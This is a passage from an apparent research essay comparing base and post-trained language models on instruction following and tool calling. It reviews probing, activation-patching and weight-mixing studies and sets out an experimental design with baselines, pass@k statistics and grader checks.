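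Qwen3-8B's tendency to make the call came mainly from the part of the prompt that describes the call format, and less from the verb "Write". With a neutral verb such as "Handle", the model still gave the call marker an average probability of 0.85, though with an analysis verb the average was 0.004. The probability fell below one in a million when the format description was removed. With only the format description and no tool described, it was close to one even for analysis verbs.

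To find what made a tool call less likely, the team broke the computation in layers 20 to 23 into small components. The components more active for analysis verbs contributed about twice as much to the difference between the runs as the components more active for action verbs, mostly by making a call less likely. Switching off the five most suppressive of the 655,360 components made the model call a tool in 25.5% of analysis requests. So in Qwen3-8B, "discuss" suppresses a call that the prompt's format section has already made likely. The same imbalance appeared in all seven models.

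The suppression also depends on the available tool. When the request used the verb "review", the model called the tool 4% of the time if the tool wrote files and 100% of the time if it submitted reviews. The model therefore responds to how well the request fits the tool, not to a fixed list of verbs.

Gong and colleagues didn't test a base model, so their results don't show where any of this came from. Post-training very probably taught Qwen3 to start a call with a special marker, as targeted training did for Santillana's model, which had almost never written its marker before. But the difference between writing a function and discussing one appears throughout ordinary text, so the suppression may come from a distinction the model had already learned, which post-training connected to a new output. Running the same prompts on Qwen3-8B-Base could help check this.

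### The same text, read differently

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters with their post-trained versions. One task asked whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. The table uses $d'$, a measure of how well a set of scores separates true from false statements. Zero is chance, a negative value means false statements tend to score higher than true ones, and 4.54 is the maximum here.

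| Model | Probe, base | Answers, base | Answers, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |

A probe could perfectly tell true from false in all six base models, but four of the models answered badly and improved with post-training. The two Gemma base models seldom answered with "True" or "False", so their figures are less certain. Laubrock suspects that the OLMo 3 and Qwen3 base models answered well because they had already been trained on instruction-like data, as OLMo 3 certainly had.

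By contrast, post-training made the models worse at judging whether a person or an AI had written a German text. On average, $d'$ fell by 0.34 across the six families. Probes still separated the two kinds of text well, but so did classifiers that only counted words. Including sixteen labelled examples in the prompt usually improved the answers of both base and post-trained models, but the post-trained model remained worse in all five comparisons.

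Laubrock copied hidden states between the base model and the version after supervised fine-tuning to find where the change lay. On summaries of textbook chapters, the Apertus base model had a $d'$ of 0.43 and the tuned version −0.04. Replacing the tuned version's states for the text with the base model's, halfway through the network, left its $d'$ at −0.11. Replacing its states for the question after the text raised $d'$ to 0.41. OLMo 2 showed the same pattern. Probes trained on one version's states for the text lost little performance on the other version, but probes at the answer position lost much more.

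So post-training mostly changed how the models read the text into an answer. But there were exceptions:

- In the lower layers of Apertus, the text's own states carried part of the change on the authorship task.
- In OLMo 2, the tuned model's states for a negated statement, copied into the base model at layer 12, produced 82% of the improvement by themselves. Tuning had changed how the model represented the statement.
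- Gemma 3's states for the text changed noticeably, even though probes still transferred.
- In Gemma 3 and OLMo 3 Think, authorship became harder to read at the answer position after post-training.

Tuning changed the early layers too. Replacing only the first eight of the base Apertus model's 32 layers with tuned ones removed its ability to tell the textbook summaries apart. The combined model did worse than either original, so mixing layers causes problems of its own. Still, the result counts against defining superficial change by the output layer alone, as Chen and colleagues did. Changes this deep are compatible with Lin and colleagues' finding that few tokens shift.

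Laubrock also fine-tuned OLMo 2's base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus about 2,000 authorship judgements of news texts. Training on correct labels gave a $d'$ of 2.18 on a separate set of newspaper articles, compared with −0.06 for random labels. Probes showed almost no change in how the model represented the texts. On short chat messages, the correctly trained model scored −0.58, because the features that mark news as AI-written indicate human writing in chats. A small amount of training had linked the model's answers to information it already had, even in chats, where that information led to wrong answers.

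### Half a dose of tuning

If instruction tuning works like a drug, a smaller dose should have a smaller effect. İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving INSTRUCT Models for Free*, tested this on 18 pairs of models by mixing base weights $W_B$ with tuned weights $W_I$, in steps of one eighth:

$$W_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,W_B + \lambda\,W_I$$

They scored each mixture on 21 language tasks with worked examples in the prompt, and used AlpacaEval 2 to measure how well it answered open-ended requests. Four of the pairs show the range:

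| Model | Tasks, base | Tasks, tuned | Tasks, best mixture | Tuned share in best mixture | AlpacaEval change from tuned, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 64.8 | 60.9 | 65.9 | 2/8 | −16.6 |
| Llama-3 8B | 59.4 | 58.3 | 61.9 | 4/8 | −15.8 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 59.3 | 61.2 | 62.4 | 5/8 | −5.6 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 69.0 | 70.0 | 71.4 | 5/8 | −0.9 |

The best task score always came from less than the full amount of tuning, and in 17 of the 18 pairs a mixture of the two models beat both originals. Instruction following generally needed more tuning than the tasks did, but in many of the larger models it levelled off early. With five eighths of the full tuning, Llama-2 70B's AlpacaEval win rate was within 1% of the fully tuned model's, and its task score was 5.9% higher.

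The success of the half-and-half mixture suggests that the base and tuned models share most of their workings, since mixing incompatible ones should have worked badly. But it can't show that tuning added nothing, because a new ability stored in the weight changes could also emerge gradually as more of those changes are mixed in. Mixing only approximates stopping training early, and İrsoy and colleagues didn't measure tool calls or adherence to precise constraints. A tool-call marker might appear abruptly at some mixing ratio even if conversational ability grows smoothly.

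### Old machinery and new connections

Laubrock's base models contained information that their answers did not reflect, which is good support for the pretraining view's first claim. Its second claim, that a prompt can bring the ability out, needs a different test. If a few worked examples also corrected the Apertus base model's answers about negated statements, that would support the second claim. Otherwise, the ability would look more like something that training has to supply.

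People who hold that training instils the behaviour can argue that the connection between representing the right answer and giving it is part of the mechanism too. A model that represents the right answer but gives the wrong one isn't following the instruction. In OLMo 2, training changed the representation as well. They can add that a tool-call marker has no meaning for a model that has never been trained on it or been given a description of it.

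The intermediate position best fits most of these results, since about 2,000 examples were enough to connect existing information to an answer. The support is much weaker for tool calling than for judging statements, because the tool-need probe and the tool-call vector come entirely from post-trained models, and the tool signal Wu and colleagues found in base models may reflect only the topic of the request.

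## How to separate training from prompting for a given model

Many comparisons between base models and assistants change the weights and the prompt together, so they can't show how much of the difference comes from training. Anyone who has both sets of weights can vary the weights and the prompt separately, as the design below does for a single model. Small models make this practical. Schall and de Melo (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, ran a simpler version on eleven models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, using about 1,200 hours on one GPU.

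### Twenty-four conditions

The design crosses three factors, which gives 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 conditions:

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Weights | Base; lightly tuned; post-trained |
| Prompt | Bare request; transcript frame; worked examples; best prompt from a fixed search |
| Decoding | Free; enforced by a grammar |

The base model should be the last checkpoint before post-training. If the developer has also released a checkpoint from before mid-training, as with Olmo 3, that checkpoint is worth adding as a fourth set of weights. The post-trained model gets prompts in its own chat template, since that is how people use it, and the base model gets them in plain text.

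The lightly tuned version is the base model fine-tuned on about a thousand ordinary questions and answers that contain no tool calls and none of the constraints in the test. This teaches the model to answer and stop, but not to do the task. If its tool calling improves anyway, the base model probably failed mainly because it wasn't answering. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) discusses a related practice called train-before-test, which gives every model the same training before a comparison so that familiarity with the test doesn't determine the result. It warns that different fine-tuning sets can give the same base model very different reasoning scores, so making two lightly tuned versions from different data is safer.

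Light tuning can also do harm. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 200 expert records of searching for answers. On questions that needed two searches in sequence, the number it solved at least once in 64 attempts fell from 77 to 73 out of 100. The average number of different search sequences per question also fell, from 40 to 15.

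The search for the best prompt has to be equally extensive for every set of weights. One option is to write 100 candidate prompts, try each on 100 practice requests, and keep the one that scores highest. Each model may end up with a different prompt. The practice requests have to be separate from the test because the best of 100 candidates will score well partly by luck.

Worked examples can raise a score without helping the model do the task. Nguyen and colleagues found that examples made answers easier for a program to extract but did little to improve reasoning. A useful control is to swap the answers among the examples, so that each question is paired with another question's answer. If the score hardly falls, the examples were mainly showing the model the expected answer format.

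The prompt, including any request for a format, must stay the same whether the grammar is on or off. Otherwise, the loss of accuracy that Lee and colleagues traced mainly to the request could look like an effect of the grammar. The grammar doesn't have to enforce JSON, and Nguyen and colleagues also applied constrained decoding to plain text. In a tool-calling test, the grammar should allow an ordinary reply as well as a call, so that the model can decline to make one.

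### An invented result

Suppose an experimenter runs four of the conditions on IFEval's 541 prompts, all with free decoding, and gets these invented pass rates:

| Weights | Bare request | Best prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 30% | 55% |
| Post-trained | 80% | 85% |

The post-trained model leads by 50 points on bare requests, and the best prompt closes half of that gap. The remaining 25 points are what training adds beyond this particular prompt, and a longer search for prompts might reduce them.

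For a pass rate $p$ on $n$ prompts, the 95% interval is approximately

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 541 prompts, the 95% margin of error is 3.9 points either way for a score of 30%, 4.2 for 55% and 3.4 for 80%. The share recovered is less certain than any single score because it depends on three of them. If the three are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the share runs from about 40% to 60%. But every model answers the same prompts, so it is better to resample the prompts many times and recalculate the share each time, which usually gives a narrower interval. Neither method accounts for chance variation in the prompt search or in a single fine-tuning run. The experimenter has to repeat the search and the tuning to measure that.

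The fourth score, 85%, shows why there is no single answer to how much comes from training. From the base model with a bare request to the post-trained model with the best prompt, the score rises by 55 points. If the prompt comes first, it adds 25 points and training adds 30. If training comes first, it adds 50 points and the prompt adds only 5. The difference between the two orders is the interaction:

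$$(85 - 80) - (55 - 30) = -20$$

The interaction is negative because the prompt and the training partly produce the same improvement. Either one alone can provide about 20 of the same points, which are credited to whichever is added first. Averaging the two orders would give the prompt 15 points and training 40, but these averages don't match the gains in either order, so publishing all four scores is better.

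### Interactions and chance scores in real data

Schall and de Melo's results show a much larger interaction between the prompt and the grammar. They tested models on SQuAD, questions about short passages, and counted an answer as right if it contained the correct words. With nine worked examples and an ordinary prompt, the Mistral-7B base model scored 64.7%. When they kept that prompt but used a grammar to enforce a JSON format, the score fell to 4.6%. With the grammar still in place, a prompt written for the JSON format raised it to 71.5%. For the tuned Mistral, the same change of prompt under the grammar raised the score only from 70.9% to 73.7%.

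Someone who tested only the 4.6% condition would have concluded that the base model can't answer questions in JSON. There is no result for the JSON prompt without the grammar, so we can't tell whether the grammar helped once the prompt was right.

They also ran IFEval, where the grammar required the whole reply to sit in a JSON field called "answer". These are the strict prompt-level scores:

| Model | Base, free | Base, enforced | Tuned, free | Tuned, enforced |
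|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.8% | 16.6% | 77.4% | 38.6% |
| DeepSeek | 16.1% | 14.4% | 36.8% | 19.8% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 11.5% | 18.7% | 29.4% | 20.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 17.9% | 12.8% | 49.2% | 31.4% |
| OLMo-7B | 20.5% | 14.2% | 31.6% | 18.5% |

Schall and de Melo conclude that enforcing the grammar improves most base models, but it improved only two of the five on each of IFEval and SQuAD. The pattern is clearer for tuned models, since enforcement lowered all five IFEval scores.

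Even Llama's rise from 1.8% to 16.6% may have nothing to do with following instructions. In *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models*, Zhou and Shbita (2026) scored a pretend model that answers every IFEval prompt with "AAA". It got 17.55, close to GPT-2's 19.72, because "AAA" satisfies some constraints, such as length limits and letter counts. The two papers may not report the same IFEval metric, but all five base-model scores with the grammar enforced lie between 12.8% and 18.7%, so the grammar may only have raised Llama to the level of a fixed string. Without the grammar, Llama scored below that level, perhaps because its output ran past the length limits.

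Any test of a base model therefore needs a few trivial baselines, such as a fixed string, a copy of the prompt and an answer to some other prompt. If a fixed string gets 18%, the invented base model's 30% is only 12 points above that baseline. Subtracting 18 points from every score doesn't change the share of the gap that a prompt recovers, since the differences between scores stay the same.

### Four scores for tool calling

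A single success rate for tool calls doesn't show which part failed, so an experimenter should score syntax, tool choice, arguments and declining to call a tool separately. Suppose 200 requests need a tool. The parser finds a valid call in 160 replies, 120 of those name the right tool, and 90 of those have the right arguments. The overall success rate is 45%, while the rates for the three steps are 80%, 75% and 75%. The counts matter as well as the rates, because each later rate covers only the requests that passed the earlier steps, which may be the easier ones.

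*Live API-Bench* (Elder, Murthi and colleagues, 2025) gives a case in which the overall completion rate would have been misleading. It tested GPT-4o on database questions that often need several calls to seven general tools, either through OpenAI's native interface or with the tools described in the prompt. GPT-4o completed 3% of the tasks in both modes, but it chose tools better in native mode and filled in their arguments better in prompted mode. Its F1 score for choosing tools, which penalises both missed and unneeded calls, was 0.66 in native mode and 0.20 in prompted mode. Its score for arguments, which counted only calls to the right tool, was 0.42 in native mode and 0.71 in prompted mode.

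A test of whether a model declines to call tools it doesn't need can pair each request that needs a tool with a similar one that doesn't, such as "What is the weather in Oslo?" and "Write a short poem about the weather in Oslo." The chance score is 50%, averaged over both kinds of request, because a base model that never calls a tool is right only on the poems and a model that always calls one is right only on the weather questions. Santillana's smaller model, which wrote calls easily, made one at all 15 training checkpoints on an example whose system message told it not to.

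For tools, the design needs two more changes, applied separately and together. One replaces each tool's name with a neutral label. The other replaces the usual call format with one the experimenter has made up and explained in the prompt, for example:

```
<<func_3 :: location -> Oslo, Norway :: units -> celsius>>
```

If the post-trained model's lead over the base model disappears only with the new format, training mostly taught the model a notation. If the lead disappears with the new names, training taught the model to associate requests with particular names, as supervised fine-tuning did in Lv and colleagues' experiments. If the lead remains after both changes, training probably taught something more general about using tools.

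This works only if the descriptions are good enough. When Elder and colleagues replaced tool names with labels such as "func_3", agents lost about 3% on a collection of tools with detailed descriptions, but their success fell almost to zero on two collections of generic tools. The names of the generic tools had contained information that the descriptions left out, so the second result doesn't show that the agents had memorised the names.

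### Many attempts at the same task

A base model that fails once may still be able to do the task. If it succeeds with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

With $p$ = 2% and $k$ = 100, the chance of at least one correct answer in $k$ independent samples is 87%. Such a model can do the task in the sense that repeated sampling will probably produce a correct answer. It isn't reliable, because a user who samples once gets a wrong answer 98% of the time.

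Allowing many attempts also helps a model that is only guessing. On a question with four options, ten random guesses include the right answer 94% of the time. The mindless baselines should therefore be given as many attempts as the models.

In practice, the experimenter doesn't know $p$ and estimates the result from $n$ attempts, of which $c$ succeeded:

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

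This is the chance that $k$ of the attempts, chosen at random, include at least one success. With 2 successes in 64 attempts, the chance is 29% for $k = 10$. Sampling needs some randomness, because a model that always picks the most probable token will write the same answer every time.

Failing all 64 attempts doesn't prove that a model is incapable, because the 95% upper limit on $p$, its success rate per attempt, is still 4.6%. This matters for Zhai and colleagues' main claim that reinforcement learning lets an agent solve problems it couldn't solve before at any number of attempts. On the two-search questions, training raised the number solved at least once in 64 attempts from 77 to 81 out of 100, while success on a single attempt fell slightly, from 36.3% to 33.5%. If training only made the agent more reliable, it would raise single-attempt success without raising the number solved in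 64 attempts.

The evidence is thin, however. The trained agent solved five questions the original had failed, but it also failed one the original had solved. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would happen about 22% of the time. Zhai and colleagues also found that training mainly shifted the agent towards strategies it already used, which fits improved reliability at least as well as new ability.

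All conditions should allow the same number of tool calls per attempt. Otherwise, a difference caused by the call limit will look like a difference between the models. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, an agent must first find the director, then search for that person. If the agent can search only once per attempt, more attempts won't help it look up the second fact.

### Whether a base model is attempting an answer

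Besides warning that a base model's output may not be a genuine attempt at an answer, Chan and colleagues object to testing base models by prompting at all. They call the problem the instruction-following confound. They compare it to asking how well a medical classifier trained to spot tumours can guess patients' gender. Even if it guesses less well for older people, that shows nothing about how a classifier trained to predict gender would behave.

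Researchers tested 13 base models on unfinished arguments, 7,600 of a valid form and 7,600 of an invalid one. A valid prompt was "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore," which is correctly completed with "Sam made dinner." In the invalid form, the second sentence was "Sam made dinner," so "Ann had lunch" doesn't follow. Most of the models completed most prompts of both kinds with the name that hadn't been repeated, followed by the same words as in the first sentence. This simple pattern gives a valid conclusion for the first form and a fallacy for the second, so the correct completions aren't evidence that the models reason logically.

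The experiment is a good reason to pair test items so that the surface pattern gives the right answer in only one of them, as with the weather question and the poem. It doesn't show that post-training solves the problem, because Chan and colleagues didn't run the same prompts on tuned models. They also didn't ask for a valid conclusion in the prompts.

Chan and colleagues answer three objections:

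- Base models often train on instructions, so the line between the two kinds of model is blurred. They reply that pretraining text doesn't deliberately leave out mistakes, whereas developers select post-training data for correct answers.
- Steering can make a base model follow instructions. They accept this, but say the researcher has to show that it worked before drawing conclusions about ability.
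- Base models' scores often predict how well they will do after post-training. They agree that this is useful for developers, but such scores can't separate better reasoning from better instruction following.

The first reply is weaker for models such as Olmo 3, because some of their mid-training data came from a dataset made for instruction tuning. The other two replies are sound, but they support measuring the confound more than avoiding base models. Chan and colleagues recommend that researchers concentrate on tuned models, which makes sense for studying reasoning but doesn't help determine what tuning added.

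One way to measure it is to count attempts. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each base model's output answered the question or merely continued the text, regardless of quality. With such a count, a score splits into two parts:

$$\text{score} = \text{share of attempts} \times \text{accuracy when attempting}$$

A base model that scores 30% may attempt 40% of the requests and get 75% of those right, or attempt all of them and get 30% right. A prompt or a little tuning might fix the first model by getting it to attempt more requests. The second has more to learn, or needs a prompt that does more than encourage it to answer. Attempt rate and accuracy can't be separated perfectly, because a model may be more likely to attempt easy requests.

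Chan and colleagues say worked examples could in theory solve the problem, but warn that the model may copy the examples' format or how often each answer appears in them. The swapped-answer control tests for some of this copying. The lightly tuned model provides a second check, since it has been trained to attempt answers but not on the task itself.

### Templates, graders and labels

A chat template from another model can ruin a base model's score. Liu and colleagues tried several prompts on the Qwen2.5-Math-7B base model, always taking the most probable token. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, the results were:

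| Prompt | Score |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 69.0% |
| Four worked examples | 61.6% |
| Qwen's chat template | 50.6% |
| Template used for DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 0.0% |

The last template is mostly ordinary English describing a user and an assistant who thinks before answering, so avoiding special markers isn't enough. But the Llama and DeepSeek base models answered more questions with it than without it, so no single template is fair to every model. A poor choice also distorts studies of training. Liu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning may first have to rebuild ability that a mismatched template destroyed.

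How a model responds to a template can also reveal something about its training. The Qwen2.5 base models always answered without any template, and Liu and colleagues suspect that their pretraining included questions joined directly to answers. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often and seemed closest to a pure base model. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B already uses its chat template correctly as a base model, whereas Llama 3.1 8B didn't use one consistently until training also changed its output layer. These signs are only hints. A model trained on old text, such as talkie, is a much safer choice for a test that must exclude modern instruction data.

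Zhai and colleagues, like Kovalenko and Redchych, use "base" for a model that is already an assistant, in this case Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Their results therefore concern what reinforcement learning adds to an instruction-tuned model. Checking the full name of the released weights helps avoid this confusion in any paper.

A grader can count too many tool calls or too few. Besides the lenient program that counted mentions of a tool as calls, Santillana describes an earlier one that would have missed even a perfect call because it deleted special tokens from the output. It also left out the system message that every training example contained. One version of the model scored zero out of eight under that program, and Santillana now treats the version as untested.

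The probability of a tool call also has to be measured at the right position. Santillana's smaller model had learnt to write a line break before the marker that opens a call. The marker's probability was below one in a billion directly after the assistant label, but 0.99998 after the line break. Measuring only directly after the label would have wrongly suggested that the model never calls tools.

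Running a few test replies through the grader before the experiment can catch faults like these. The replies should include a perfect call, a call with a wrong argument, and a paragraph that only mentions the tool. If the grader is a language model, it should grade the same replies more than once. Zhou and Shbita report that scores on ComplexBench, a test of requests with several constraints, vary by up to 2% when the same grader grades the same outputs again.

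### When only an API is available

The public can send prompts to many of the strongest models but can't download their weights. An experimenter can still compare bare prompts with carefully written ones, native tool calling with prompted tool calling, familiar tools with renamed ones, and strict output settings with ordinary ones. They can also make repeated attempts and use the four tool scores. Elder and colleagues compared GPT-4o's two modes this way, though the interface restricted the test by limiting tool names to 64 characters.

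All of these tests use one set of weights, which the developer has already trained to follow instructions. They can show how much a prompt changes the finished model, but not how much training added, because there are no results from its base model to compare against. An open model of similar strength can't stand in for that base model, since its training may have been quite different.

An outsider also can't usually see whether the provider adds a hidden system message, repairs malformed calls or updates the model between two runs. A perfect syntax score through an API could therefore come from the weights, a grammar or a repair program. When the strict setting is on, the experimenter at least knows that the decoder is involved. To learn more, the experimenter needs access to the base model, which OpenAI gave Zhao and colleagues for GPT-4.

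### Results that would count against each position

It would be strong evidence against the pretraining view if a base model stayed close to chance with its best prompt, even after much longer prompt searches and hundreds of attempts. If the model did badly with every prompt but well after light tuning, that would be evidence only against the claim that a prompt can bring the ability out. The ability itself would still have come from pretraining.

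The training view predicts that prompting will leave a substantial gap between a base model and its post-trained version. That prediction would fail if one fixed prompt, found with a modest search, made a base model trained without instruction data as good as the post-trained version on single attempts. The match would also have to hold over several turns, with new kinds of constraint and with an unfamiliar tool-call format, since a prompt that worked only on IFEval could be exploiting a narrow test.

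The intermediate position is harder to refute because it is compatible with mixed results. It would be undermined by a base model that never beats chance over many attempts and improves only in proportion to task-specific training. In the terms of *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, access to the pretrained weights would then hardly shorten the program needed for the task. It would also be undermined if base models did as well as assistants with any sensible prompt, because post-training could then do little to make the behaviour easier to elicit.

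Experimenters need to define "substantial" and "modest" numerically before the experiment starts. They might decide that a prompt recovering less than 10% of the gap counts against the pretraining view, and that one recovering more than 90% counts against the training view. The invented model, where the prompt recovers 50%, would refute neither. Experimenters also need to decide beforehand which conditions to compare, because with 24 conditions somebody can nearly always find a pair that suits either side.
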